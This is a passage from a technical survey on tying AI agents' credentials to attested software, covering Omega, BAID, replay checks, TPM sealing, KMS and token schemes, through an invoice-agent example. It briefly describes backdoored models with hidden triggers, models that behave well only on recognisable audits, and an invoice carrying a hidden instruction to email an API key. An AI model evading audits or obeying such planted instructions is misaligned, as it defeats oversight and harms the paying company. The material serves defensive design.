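A single hash of a whole virtual machine would change whenever anything inside it changed, without showing whether the cause was a new model or a new driver. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Omega that measures the layers separately. Omega runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine on an AMD processor and uses an H100 GPU to run the model.

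1. Before the virtual machine starts, the processor measures a small program called the trusted monitor.
2. The monitor provides a TPM in software. This virtual TPM records the firmware and the system kernel as they load, and start-up stops if either differs from the reference values stored in the monitor.
3. The system checks the GPU's own attestation and opens an encrypted channel to it.
4. The user sends a nonce and receives the processor's signed report, which includes the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a fresh public key. The user does this once and then encrypts every request with a key agreed in the exchange.
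5. When a user first calls an agent, Omega fetches and measures its code, model, policy and adapters. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model to a task, so a hash of the base model alone would miss a change to it.
6. After each request, Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result. It returns these with the stored measurements from step 5.

In the paper's sample program, the agent's code includes its instructions to the model. If the invoice agent were written the same way, Tuesday's edit would change the measurement of the code and leave the other layers unchanged.

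Over 100 runs, attestation took an average of 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for the input and output. This adds about 26 seconds to the first request, but later requests can reuse the stored measurements, so attestation adds only about 0.2 seconds to each. Bodea and colleagues also timed agents on web tasks with a small Llama model. Each turn took 36% longer than in ordinary containers and 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines, but 5% to 20% less time than with a separate protected virtual machine for each agent. These comparisons exclude measurement time.

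The tested prototype also lacked a major part of Omega's design, the use of processor privilege levels to separate agents from the software that measures them. The tests ran without measured boot as well. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, but the strength of the separation remains untested. Without it, an agent that escaped its process might be able to change the stored measurements that later reports reuse.

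The team used a program called the Tamarin Prover to check the attestation protocol. The analysis showed that if a user accepts a report, the result came from a genuine Omega system, assuming that the hardware's reports and the connections to the registry are sound. The analysis did not cover the code that implements the protocol.

Omega's evidence may also arrive too late for payments, because the user receives the measurements of the agent's code and model together with the result, when the invoice agent may already have sent the money. To check the evidence first, a payment system would need Omega to provide the stored measurements before the agent acts. Even then, the evidence would not cover what happens to a component after Omega has checked it, since the threat model assumes that a component keeps behaving as measured. Omega encrypts the agent's long-term memory and detects attempts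 to restore an old copy, but if the agent itself stores a false account number, Omega protects that number like any other data.

### A proof that the approved program produced the output

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular program produced a particular output even if the machine that ran it is in an attacker's hands. A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs an ordinary program and generates a proof of the run, which anyone can check without repeating the work or seeing the private inputs. BAID, the system that ties an agent's identity to a commitment to its program, uses such proofs. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, define the statement to prove as follows:

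$$P(x_{\text{pub}}, x_{\text{prv}}) = y \ \wedge\ \text{CommitProg}(P) = C_P$$

The proof shows that program *P* turned a public input and a private input into the output *y*, and that *P* is the program behind the registered commitment *C*<sub>*P*</sub>. The commitment works like a hash, so an altered program has a different commitment. A thief who steals the agent's keys and runs other code can sign messages, but cannot produce a valid proof for *C*<sub>*P*</sub>.

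The protocol begins with the person operating the agent. A camera takes a picture of the operator's face, a neural network turns it into 128 numbers, and the agent proves that these are close enough to a stored set. Next, the agent proves that the hash of its local configuration matches the one its owner registered on a blockchain. After that, it produces a new proof for each turn of the task, which establishes three things:

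- The proof from the previous step is valid, so nobody can leave out, repeat or reorder steps.
- The language model's reply came from the provider's server. The agent shows this by proving facts about the encrypted web connection.
- The approved code processed that reply, called the tool and updated the agent's state.

Lin and colleagues timed the proofs on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory:

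| Step | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Turn 3 | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

The programs ran in 9 to 19 milliseconds, so nearly all the time went into proving. Proving a three-turn task took about 2 minutes 40 seconds. That delay could be acceptable to a company that pays its invoices overnight, but not to a customer waiting for a chat reply. According to the paper's appendix, proofs keep a constant size of 150 to 250 KB, but in the measurements each step added about 250 KB. At that rate, the proof for a twenty-turn task would reach about 5.5 MB.

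BAID sends the prompt to a remote service and proves which server replied, but not the language model's computation, so the provider could switch models without invalidating any proof. Zhou describes BAID as proving the entire computation of a model with 7 billion parameters in about 120 seconds, and then claims a method 690 times faster. Nothing in Lin and colleagues' paper supports the 120-second figure, and the two methods prove different things in any case.

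The face check also has a gap. Its proof shows that the agent's machine has two similar sets of numbers, but not that one of them came from a camera. An attacker who controls the machine could read the stored set from the configuration file and submit it twice. The paper's own threat model includes a malicious machine, so this attack is realistic.

BAID therefore replaces trust in the server with trust in the proof software, the blockchain record and the security of web connections. The payment system also has to require a proof with every payment. If it accepts a signature alone, an altered agent with a stolen key can pay anyone.

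### Replaying recorded model calls

A verifier can test a hosted model from outside by resending a recorded request and comparing the answers. In Zhou's protocol, the record contains the input, the random seed and the model version. The verifier runs the declared model on the same input and calculates a score called CharMatch. This score is the number of positions where the two answers have the same character, divided by the length of the longer answer, so identical answers score 1. The check passes if the score reaches a threshold θ.

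The verifier needs the real input, because a dishonest agent could otherwise invent an input that justifies its output. Zhou therefore has the sender and the agent both sign a hash of each message. If the sender is honest, the agent cannot replace the message afterwards.

Some simple probability shows how much a series of clean checks is worth. Suppose that someone has substituted another model, and that its answers fail the check at a rate *e*. It passes one check with probability 1 − *e*, and *n* independent checks with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the largest *e* that is still plausible after *n* clean checks, set this probability to 5%:

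$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 100 clean checks, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the model deviates on at most 2.95% of requests. After 20 clean checks, the bound is 13.9%. The bound is approximately 3/*n* for *n* clean checks, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Zhou uses a 99% confidence level, which raises the bound after 100 clean checks to 4.5%.

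An error rate of 3% is high for payments. If the company pays 300 invoices a month, the bound allows almost nine wrong answers, and a thief may need only one. A model that diverts one payment in 10,000 would pass all 100 checks 99% of the time.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- **The checks are a random sample of real requests.** Zhou suggests periodic audits with about 50 prompts for each of the agent's skills. If those prompts are recognisable, a dishonest model can behave well on them and badly elsewhere. It is safer to pick past requests at random after the agent has answered them.
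- **The verifier can run the declared model.** For a hosted model, the provider has to keep the same version available and serve it honestly during the check.
- **A harmful answer fails the check.** Take a payment instruction of 200 characters with one wrong digit in the account number. It scores 0.995, which passes even the 0.98 threshold that Zhou sets for code. For the invoice agent, the verifier should compare the account number and amount exactly.
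- **The honest model passes.** The formula applies only to a run without failures. If an honest model fails one check in twenty because its wording varies, it has less than a 1% chance of passing 100 in a row.

Zhou tested how far models repeat themselves, using nine models from seven providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The test had 100 prompts of six types, with ten repetitions and the temperature at 0. (These numbers imply 9,000 calls, but the paper reports 5,400.) Average CharMatch scores between answers from the same model were as follows:

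| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Answers from different models scored 0.114 on average, so every model resembled itself more than the others, though the difference is small for Kimi K2.5. The best single threshold for telling the same model from a different one was 0.146. The accuracy statistic that Zhou reports implies that, at this threshold, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions add up to about 43 percentage points. One check is therefore weak evidence, and for the less repeatable models, a long series of checks would probably include a false alarm even if nobody had changed anything. Prose is even harder to check. Zhou proposes a threshold of 0.10 for it and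 writes that the average score between different models is well below this, but the average of 0.114 is above it.

Replay did better against deliberately altered models. Zhou retrained three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to contain hidden triggers, and replay detected the change in about 99% of trials using only ten prompts. But these models were easy to detect. They scored just 0.057 against their originals, so the retraining had changed their ordinary writing as well as their response to the trigger. Zhou acknowledges that subtler methods might escape detection.

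Each check requires another model call, so checking every call at least doubles the computing bill. The verifier also has to see confidential invoices. Zhou offers a zero-knowledge version that proves the two answers match without revealing them, which takes 0.17 seconds for an answer of about 1,000 characters. That proof does not show that the declared model wrote the second answer, so the verifier has to trust whoever ran the replay. If the invoice agent gets its supplier data from another agent that nobody can replay, the check can pass even when that data is false, because it shows only that the invoice agent's model handled the data properly.

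### Choosing a method

These methods measure different parts of the agent, so a company may need more than one. If the company runs the invoice agent on its own servers and rents the model, host measurement can cover the code and prompt, while replay gives some evidence about the model. If a cloud company runs the servers, a trusted execution environment is better for the code and prompt.

The papers on the newer methods, Omega, BAID and replay, are unreviewed preprints, as is the survey by Forough and colleagues. None lists a journal or conference that has accepted it. The performance figures below come from the systems' own designers.

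| Method | Choose it when | You have to trust | Cost | Leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library inside the agent | You want to catch honest mistakes | All code in the process, and the server | Microseconds | Whatever altered code hides |
| Host measurement (SPIRE) | You run your own servers | Kernel, container software, administrators | Upkeep of registered entries | Prompts and code from outside the image |
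| TPM | You fear an altered operating system | Chip and first firmware | Upkeep of a long approved list | Changes in memory after loading |
| Trusted execution environment (Omega) | Someone else runs the servers | Hardware makers, and software inside the boundary | About 26 s at first, then 0.2 s per request; turns 7–36% slower than without protection | Outside tools and services; changes after loading |
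| Zero-knowledge proof (BAID) | You trust neither the server nor its hardware, and can wait | Proof software, blockchain record, web encryption | 15–40 s to prove each step, under 0.1 s to verify | The remote model's computation |
| Replay | A provider runs the model | Whoever reruns the model, and the recorded inputs | One extra model call per check | Rare deviations and small changes of text |

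## Issuing credentials that only the approved software can use

A payment system accepts keys, tokens and certificates, so an agent whose software matches the approved measurement still needs one of these. The agent's own hardware can compute a key from the measurement, or release a stored key only if the measurement is correct. A cloud key service can make the same check remotely. An issuer can also compare the measurement with its records and, if they match, grant a token that lasts a few minutes.

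### Deriving the key from the code

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, the consortium that also specifies the TPM. It suits devices too small or cheap for a separate security chip, but the calculation works for any series of programs that start one another:

1. The manufacturer puts a random secret *S* in the chip. Only the fixed code that runs first after a reset can read it.
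2. That code hashes the first program, combines the hash with *S* to get a new secret *K*<sub>1</sub>, and blocks access to *S* until the next reset.
3. The first program receives *K*<sub>1</sub>, hashes the next program, computes *K*<sub>2</sub> in the same way, and erases *K*<sub>1</sub> before handing over control.

$$K_1 = F(S,\ H(\text{code}_1)), \qquad K_{n+1} = F(K_n,\ H(\text{code}_{n+1}))$$

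The function *F* is a keyed hash. Someone who has *K*<sub>2</sub> cannot work back to *K*<sub>1</sub>, and someone without *K*<sub>1</sub> cannot compute *K*<sub>2</sub>.

If the last calculation uses the hash of the invoice agent's manifest, the approved agent gets the same secret at every start. It generates its signing key from that secret, and the payment system keeps the matching public key on file. After Tuesday's edit to the prompt, the agent gets a different secret, so its signing key no longer matches the public key on file. The machine never checks the software against an approved list, so an attacker has no such check to disable.

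The method works only if each layer hides its secret from the program it starts. The hash of the approved manifest is not confidential, so an altered agent that could read the secret of the layer beneath it could compute the approved agent's key. Start-up code can erase its secret before handing over control, but an operating system keeps running beneath the agent and may need to restart it, so it must keep its secret protected in the kernel.

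Approved updates change the key too. Because every chip has its own secret, identical agents on twenty servers have twenty different keys. DICE can use certificates to avoid registering each key. Before handing over control, each layer signs a certificate that contains the next layer's public key and hash. The payment system can then start from the manufacturer's certificate and check the hashes down the chain.

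### Sealing a stored key

Sealing starts with an ordinary random key and has the hardware lock it away. The Microsoft design of 2003 sealed a trading token to a program's code ID. A TPM seals to its registers, which hold the start-up measurements:

1. An administrator gives the chip the agent's key and the register value that the approved software produces.
2. The chip encrypts the key, together with that condition, under another key that never leaves it. The result can go on an ordinary disk.
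3. When the server starts, its software hands the encrypted file back to the chip. The chip compares the current register with the stored value and returns the agent's key only if they are equal.

Once the chip has returned a key, it cannot control how the key is used. The start-up software can at least extend the register immediately afterwards, so the value no longer matches and programs that load later cannot get the key from the chip. It is safer to keep the key in the chip and have the chip sign for the agent, checking the register before each signature. A thief who copies the server's disk and memory then cannot use the copy to sign on another machine.

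Sealing also allows the agent to keep the same key after an approved update. The administrator seals the key to the new register value, and the payment system keeps the public key it already has. With DICE, the update changes the key. But with sealing, a routine firmware update can lock the agent out until someone seals the key again.

### Releasing a secret to an attested image

Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes the check in its key service. Its Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines with no disk and no network connection of their own, and each can communicate only with the virtual machine that started it. The company packs the agent's code, prompt and tools into an image, and the build tool prints the image's hash. The company then encrypts the agent's secret under a key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) and attaches a policy to that key:

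```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "role_invoice_agent"},
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "h_image"
    }
  }
}
```

When the invoice agent starts, it gets the secret as follows:

1. The agent generates a key pair inside the enclave. It asks the hypervisor, the layer that runs the virtual machines, for a signed document containing the enclave's measurements and the new public key.
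2. The agent sends this document and the encrypted secret to KMS.
3. KMS checks the signature on the document and compares the image hash with the one in the policy.
4. If they match, KMS decrypts the secret and encrypts it again under the public key from the document. The virtual machine outside the enclave passes the answer along but cannot read it.

Small mistakes in the policy can defeat the check. AWS allows a request if any statement in a policy allows it and none forbids it, so if a second statement lets the same role decrypt without the condition, the role can decrypt whatever the hash is. Anyone who can edit the policy can also remove the condition. An enclave in debug mode reports zeros instead of measurements, so it normally can't get the secret. But a developer who writes zeros into the policy to get a test working admits every image that runs in debug mode. The company also has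 to trust AWS for the hardware, the signed document and the key service.

KMS, like the TPM, cannot control the secret after releasing it. If the secret is the payment system's API key, the approved agent holds a string that anyone could use, and a hidden instruction in an invoice might lead the model to put the key in an email.

### The agent_checksum grant

An issuer can avoid handing out such a lasting secret by granting a token for each task. Most web services do this with OAuth 2.0, a framework for letting a program use an account without its owner's password. Goswami adds a new ground for granting an OAuth token, called `agent_checksum`, in the Agentic JWT draft. For the invoice agent it would work like this:

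1. The company registers the agent's name and checksum with the issuer.
2. A library inside the agent's process computes the checksum of the running agent. It sends the checksum to the issuer with the agent's name, the permissions it wants and the resource where it will use the token.
3. The issuer checks that the request uses the right grant type, that the agent is in the registry, and that the checksum equals the registered one, in that order. If the company has defined a workflow, the issuer then checks that the agent may perform the current step and has completed the required earlier ones.
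4. The issuer signs a token and returns it. Goswami recommends a lifetime of about five minutes. The token contains the agent's name, the resource, the permissions, the checksum and the agent's public key.

If the checksum differs, the issuer returns the error `agent_checksum_mismatch` and should log the event.

An altered agent can fake this checksum, but an attacker may not need the agent. In the reference implementation, the client authenticates its request with an ordinary bearer token. The checksum isn't secret, because every token the issuer grants contains it. Someone who steals the bearer token and has seen a token the issuer granted the agent earlier can send the right name and checksum from a script. Goswami permits stronger authentication for this step, and a company should use it.

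The workflow check has a similar weakness. When a payment needs a manager's approval, the issuer looks for the approval in a list of completed steps, but the client supplies that list in its request.

An issuer could keep most of the grant and replace the self-reported checksum with a signed report from a trusted execution environment. Such a report includes a hash of the agent's public key. If the issuer puts the same key in the token, the measurement, the key and the token are all tied to one running program. SPIRE similarly grants a certificate to a process that the host has measured, but the host's measurement is weaker evidence.

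The first version of Goswami's draft expired on 4 July 2026, a week after the date on the second. Drafts last six months at most, so the second will expire in late December unless Goswami renews it. Goswami discloses a US patent application, number 19/315,486, on the mechanisms the draft describes. A company would want to know the licence terms before relying on those mechanisms.

### When someone copies the token

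Suppose the invoice agent writes its token to a log file and a thief reads the log two minutes later. The thief's script sends the token to the payment system with an instruction to pay a new account. The issuer's signature is valid and the checksum is the approved one, so the payment goes through. The checksum in a token records what the issuer accepted when it granted the token, but doesn't identify the program that presents the token later.

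Theft of this kind is common. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a count by the security company GitGuardian of 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them still valid. It also describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by running the AI tools installed there to search for secrets. A five-minute token lifetime helps much less against a script that uses the token at once than against a leak that someone finds a month later.

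Proof of possession closes this gap. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), the form that NIST recommends, works in three steps:

1. The agent generates a key pair and signs its request for a token. The issuer puts a hash of the public key in the token.
2. With every later request, the agent sends a fresh signed proof. The proof contains the type of request, the address, the time, an identifier for one use, and a hash of the token.
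3. The resource checks the signature, compares the key with the hash in the token, and compares the other fields with the request it received. It should also refuse an identifier it has already seen.

Even if the log file also contains an old proof, the thief cannot use it at another address or reuse it at the same one. However, the standard proof does not cover the body of the request, which contains the account number and amount in a payment instruction. A compromised proxy between the agent and the payment system could change both without invalidating the proof. For payments, the agent should therefore also sign a hash of the body.

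Mutual TLS ties the token to a connection instead. Only the server presents a certificate on an ordinary encrypted web connection, but with mutual TLS the agent also presents one and proves that it holds the private key. The issuer puts a hash of the agent's certificate in the token, and the resource accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate. The encryption also protects the body of each request in transit. However, many companies run proxies that end the encrypted connection and open a new one to the resource, and the agent's certificate can be lost in between. Mutual TLS is therefore suited to connections inside one company's network, and DPoP to services on the public internet.

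Goswami's draft requires every token to include the agent's public key, as proof of possession does, but inconsistently requires the issuer to label the token "Bearer". A payment system that relies on the label would accept the token without a signature.

Both methods work only if altered software cannot access the private key, so the key should be derived by DICE, sealed by a TPM or released to an enclave by KMS.

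### Keeping the secret away from the agent

An approved agent can still leak a key in its memory. Two designs from 2026 keep the key in a separate program, so the agent can request an action but cannot carry it out alone.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator borrows from passkeys. A passkey is a key pair that a phone or laptop creates for a single website and uses only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. An agent has no fingerprint, so Ganesan replaces it with a mandate that a person signs in advance with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The authenticator runs outside the agent's user account and keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware. A payment then goes as follows:

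1. The agent asks for a payment. The software that launched the agent adds the payment system's address, which it takes from the live connection. The model cannot choose the address.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate allows the payment.
3. If the mandate requires approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone, and the person's passkey signs a hash of this one action.
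4. The authenticator signs the action together with a challenge from the payment system and a counter. If the counter has not increased since the last request, somebody has probably cloned the key, and the payment system revokes it.
5. The payment system checks all this and issues a short-lived token with DPoP protection.

A malicious invoice could still lead the agent to request a payment that the mandate allows, but it could not extract a key or get one used at a fake payment site.

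How far this binds the credential to approved software depends on the hardware. Ganesan defines four levels of assurance, from 0 for keys in software to 3 for a trusted execution environment that isolates the agent and measures the software running it. A laptop typically reaches level 2, where the authenticator identifies an agent by the process that launched it and, on some systems, by its code signature. Neither changes when somebody edits a prompt in a database. The mandate also has no field for a manifest hash. To catch Tuesday's edit, the company would have to require level 3 and include the prompt in what the hardware measures. Ganesan has not built the full system, so nobody knows yet how fast it would be or whether people would read the approval requests.

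The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) goes further and asks for approval of the operation itself. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, start from the observation that companies usually authorise an agent by handing it a reusable secret. They cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills, which are packaged instructions and code that extend an agent, in which 520 leaked credentials. In SUDP a custodian holds the secret, in this case the payment system's API key, in encrypted form:

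1. The agent proposes an operation *o*, such as paying €1,200 to Supplier 114 before noon, once.
2. The custodian adds a random value *r* that it will accept only once, and sends both to a clerk's device.
3. The device shows the payment. If the clerk approves, the clerk's passkey signs the value β below and also produces a key that unlocks the custodian's storage.
4. The custodian recomputes β from the operation it received and checks the signature. It then decrypts the API key, makes the payment itself, and returns only the result to the agent.

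$$\beta = H\big(\text{label} \,\|\, r \,\|\, H(o)\big)$$

The label is a fixed text that prevents anyone from reusing the signature in another protocol. If someone changes the supplier or the amount after the clerk approves, β changes and the signature fails. Copying the custodian's disk does not help a thief, because the unlocking key comes from the clerk's device.

A company that pays 300 invoices a month may not want 300 approvals. SUDP lets one signature cover an ordered list, so the clerk could approve each day's payments together. It also allows standing grants that need no further approval, which Yu and colleagues intend for low-risk tasks such as reading an inbox. Standing grants weaken the protection because the custodian has to keep the unlocking key between uses, and an attacker who breaks in during that time might find it.

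Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP has six of the seven security properties they define. The seventh, keeping the custodian's memory secret while it uses the API key, needs a trusted execution environment. They report that their implementation adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the clerk's time. In their comparison with ten other approaches, Agentic JWT gets partial marks for authorization and none for protecting secrets, because the agent ends up holding its token. SUDP does well in this comparison, as expected, since Yu and colleagues chose the criteria.

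SUDP does not check the agent's software. The agent with the edited prompt could still propose payments, and the clerk would have to spot the wrong account. A company could add the missing check by having the custodian accept proposals only from an agent with an approved measurement. The arrangement also works with a bank that does not support attestation, because the custodian presents an ordinary API key.

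### Credentials for sub-agents

The invoice agent may start other agents for parts of its work, for example one that looks up suppliers. If it passes on its own token, the lookup agent can make payments too. The rule that prevents this is that authority may only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next:

$$\text{actions}_{n+1} \subseteq \text{actions}_n, \qquad \text{limit}_{n+1} \le \text{limit}_n, \qquad \text{expiry}_{n+1} \le \text{expiry}_n$$

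An agent cannot shrink an ordinary JWT by itself, because any edit invalidates the issuer's signature. It has to go back to the issuer for a narrower one. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses a token that grows by one signed block at each step. The person or system at the start signs a block with the widest permissions, and each agent appends a block with narrower ones for the next. The resource reads the whole chain and refuses the request if any block widens what came before. For the invoice agent, a chain could look like this:

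| Holder | Allowed actions | Payment limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Read invoices, read suppliers, pay | €5,000 | 10:30 |
| Agent that matches invoices to suppliers | Read invoices, read suppliers | none allowed | 10:10 |
| Agent that looks up one supplier | Read suppliers | none allowed | 10:05 |

The first block also limits the chain to three delegations by default, and every later block must include a reason for the delegation.

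Prakash measured AIP's overhead on a laptop. A tool call over a local connection took 0.30 milliseconds without authentication, 0.52 with AIP's simple token for a single step, and 0.48 with the chained token. In ten runs with two agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2,749, or 0.086%, which is too small a delay to justify skipping the narrowing. Each block adds 340 to 380 bytes, so a chain of five delegations stays under 2.5 kilobytes.

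The security results are less informative. AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's test, but the test repeated six kinds of attack 100 times each, against checks that give the same answer every time. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They missed an overlong chain and a delegation without a stated reason, both of which break rules that AIP introduces.

The budget in an AIP block is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance, so an agent with a €5,000 limit could give ten sub-agents €5,000 each. The payment system has to add up the spending. AIP also does not stop a thief from replaying a token before it expires. It identifies agents by their keys, without a hash of their software, so an altered sub-agent that still has its key passes every check. Ganesan's design covers this last case in principle, because it requires attestation for each sub-agent's key and forbids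 a sub-agent's mandate from accepting a lower level of assurance than its parent's.

### NIST's tenets and the competing drafts

Booth (2026), two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an identity distinct from the people it works for and call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try.

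These principles count against some of the choices above. Releasing a permanent API key into an enclave gives the agent access that is neither temporary nor easy to revoke. A mandate or a custodian outside the agent fits the separation better than a token whose permissions only the agent's own code enforces. Biometric Update's summary lists no requirement to hash the agent's software, so a company could follow every principle in it and still fail to detect the edited prompt. NIST acknowledges that current standards do not meet every tenet.

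Several Internet-Drafts compete to fill the gaps. Ganesan and Prakash describe the main ones, and they suit different needs:

- **Access across a company's applications.** The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets a company's central login service decide which applications an agent may reach. Businesses have begun to adopt it, but its tokens carry no evidence about the agent's key or the machine it runs on.
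- **A signature on every request.** AAuth gives each agent its own signing key, and attestation is optional.
- **Proof of the model and policy.** The Prove-Transform-Verify protocol ties an agent's identity to TPM evidence about both, which makes it the closest to a hash of the manifest.
- **A person at the keyboard.** Condition-bounded credentials keep a key in a TPM and allow its use only while a verified user is present. That would suit a coding assistant but not an agent that pays invoices overnight.
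- **A general framework.** AIMS combines existing standards for identifying programs and granting access. An IETF working group is developing it, but when Prakash reviewed it in early 2026, its authorization section still contained a placeholder.

All of these are works in progress. A company that needs something now can use the finished standards that these build on (OAuth, DPoP and mutual TLS) and put the manifest hash in a custom field.

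### The invoice agent's token

Suppose the company takes that route. The invoice agent runs in a trusted execution environment, generates its key there, and sends the issuer a signed report. The issuer finds the approved hash and grants this token, shown with placeholders for names and hashes:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-issuer",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "sub": "accounts-payable",
  "act": {"sub": "invoice-agent"},
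  "scope": "payments:create",
  "limit_eur": 5000,
  "manifest_hash": "H",
  "cnf": {"jkt": "h_public_key"},
  "iat": 1793610000,
  "exp": 1793610300,
  "jti": "token-4821"
}
```

The field `sub` identifies the department the agent acts for, and `act` the agent itself. The field `cnf` holds the hash of the agent's public key, `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry in seconds, and `jti` is the token's own number. With each payment the agent sends a DPoP proof, to which the company has added a hash of the payment instruction. The gate in front of the payment system then makes these checks in order, much as Ganesan proposes for services that accept the Agent Authenticator:

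1. The issuer's signature on the token is valid. Until the gate has checked this, anyone could have written the other fields.
2. The token comes from the company's issuer, names this payment system, has not expired and is not on the list of revoked tokens.
3. The manifest hash is still on the approved list. The gate can skip this check if it relies on the issuer's decision.
4. The key that signed the proof matches the hash in `cnf`, and the signature is valid.
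5. The proof is recent, its identifier is new, and it matches the token, the address and the payment instruction.
6. The token's permissions and limit cover the payment, and so do the payment system's own rules.
7. If the rules require a person's approval, a valid approval of this exact payment is attached.

The gate makes the payment only if every check succeeds. Here is how it would handle some attempts:

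| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent with the edited prompt asks for a token | The issuer refuses, so the gate receives no request |
| Someone presents a token for the supplier database | Fails check 2 |
| A thief sends a copied token from another machine | Fails check 4 |
| A thief resends a copied token with its old proof | Fails check 5 |
| A proxy changes the account number on the way | Fails check 5 |
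| The approved agent asks to pay €9,000 | Fails check 6 |
| An attacker changes the running agent's code in memory, then asks to pay €1,200 | Payment |

In the last case, the agent still has its genuine key and token. The token expires within five minutes, but the agent can get another if the hardware measured the agent only when it was loaded.

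## Withdrawing access after a change, and admitting approved updates

When somebody edits the invoice agent's prompt, the manifest's hash changes, but the token the agent already holds keeps working. The agent loses access only after someone measures it again, finds the mismatch and acts on it. Requiring an exact match also locks out legitimate updates until someone approves them, so the company needs a procedure for approving updates.

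### When to measure

Measuring once at start-up adds the least overhead, but the result stands until the next restart, which may be weeks away, and it cannot cover a prompt that the agent fetches from a database before each task. If the issuer requires a new measurement whenever the agent renews its token, an altered agent keeps its access only until the current token expires. An issuer that accepts the same start-up report at every renewal cannot detect changes made since start-up.

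A gate could also require a measurement with every request. Hashing a manifest is fast enough for that, but fresh hardware evidence can take seconds to produce, as it did with Omega. A company can reserve the extra measurements for the most important requests. For example, it could measure only at each renewal while the agent reads invoices, then measure again before the agent pays one.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, checks each request once, as it enters the system. Before the agent's model runs, a monitor compares the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt with values recorded at set-up, and refuses the request if any differ. One request can lead to dozens of model and tool calls, but the monitor does not repeat the check on a timer. The design exists only as a simulation, in which the comparison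 runs in the same process and produces no signed evidence.

### Between the check and the use

Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". A program verifies something, the thing changes, and the program acts as if it had not. The gap can occur even during measurement. Suppose a library reads the prompt file to hash it, and the agent then opens the file again to load it. An attacker who swaps the file between the two reads can get a hostile prompt loaded under an approved hash. Reading the file once, hashing those bytes in memory and giving the same bytes to the model prevents this.

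Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the same race in data that agents check themselves, such as a file or an API reply. They built a benchmark of 66 tasks and tried three countermeasures: rewriting prompts, monitoring the data for changes, and fusing tools so that less can happen between a check and an action. Together, these cut the rate of vulnerabilities in the agents' runs from 12% to 8%. The remaining vulnerabilities are a reason to put the final check in the gate rather than rely on the agent.

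Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found four recurring defects, one of which is authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever". This happens when a permission remains valid after its task ends, or when a tool server changes its definition after a client has approved it. Researchers tend to study these problems separately, but checking again immediately before use could help with both.

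Queued payments add another delay. If the invoice agent submits a payment at 10:00 for the bank to execute overnight, and the company withdraws the agent's access at 11:00, the payment is already in the queue. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol from the company ChainIT, handles such cases by setting a maximum age for each piece of evidence and applying that limit when someone relies on the evidence, such as when a payment starts or a person approves one. The payment system should check queued payments again at execution.

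### How many calls get through

Suppose that the agent makes *r* calls a minute and that the issuer measures it only when renewing a token with a lifetime of *T* minutes. If somebody changes the software immediately after a renewal, the token keeps working for almost the full *T* minutes. If the change falls at a random moment, half the lifetime remains on average:

$$N_{\text{max}} = rT, \qquad N_{\text{average}} = \frac{rT}{2}$$

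Goswami writes that agents can make thousands of API calls an hour without human oversight, so 40 calls a minute, or 2,400 an hour, is a plausible rate for a busy agent. At that rate, an agent whose software has changed can make up to 600 more calls, and 300 on average, before its 15-minute token expires.

A revocation notice makes the gate refuse a credential before it expires, but it can't be sent until someone detects the change. If detecting the change takes *d* minutes and delivering the notice takes *p* minutes, the altered agent makes *r*(*d* + *p*) calls. The table includes a notice that takes 30 seconds to arrive, first with instant detection and then with a monitor that measures the agent once a minute.

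| Arrangement | Longest exposure | Most calls | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at start-up only, restart every 30 days | 30 days | 1,728,000 | 864,000 |
| 15-minute token | 15 min | 600 | 300 |
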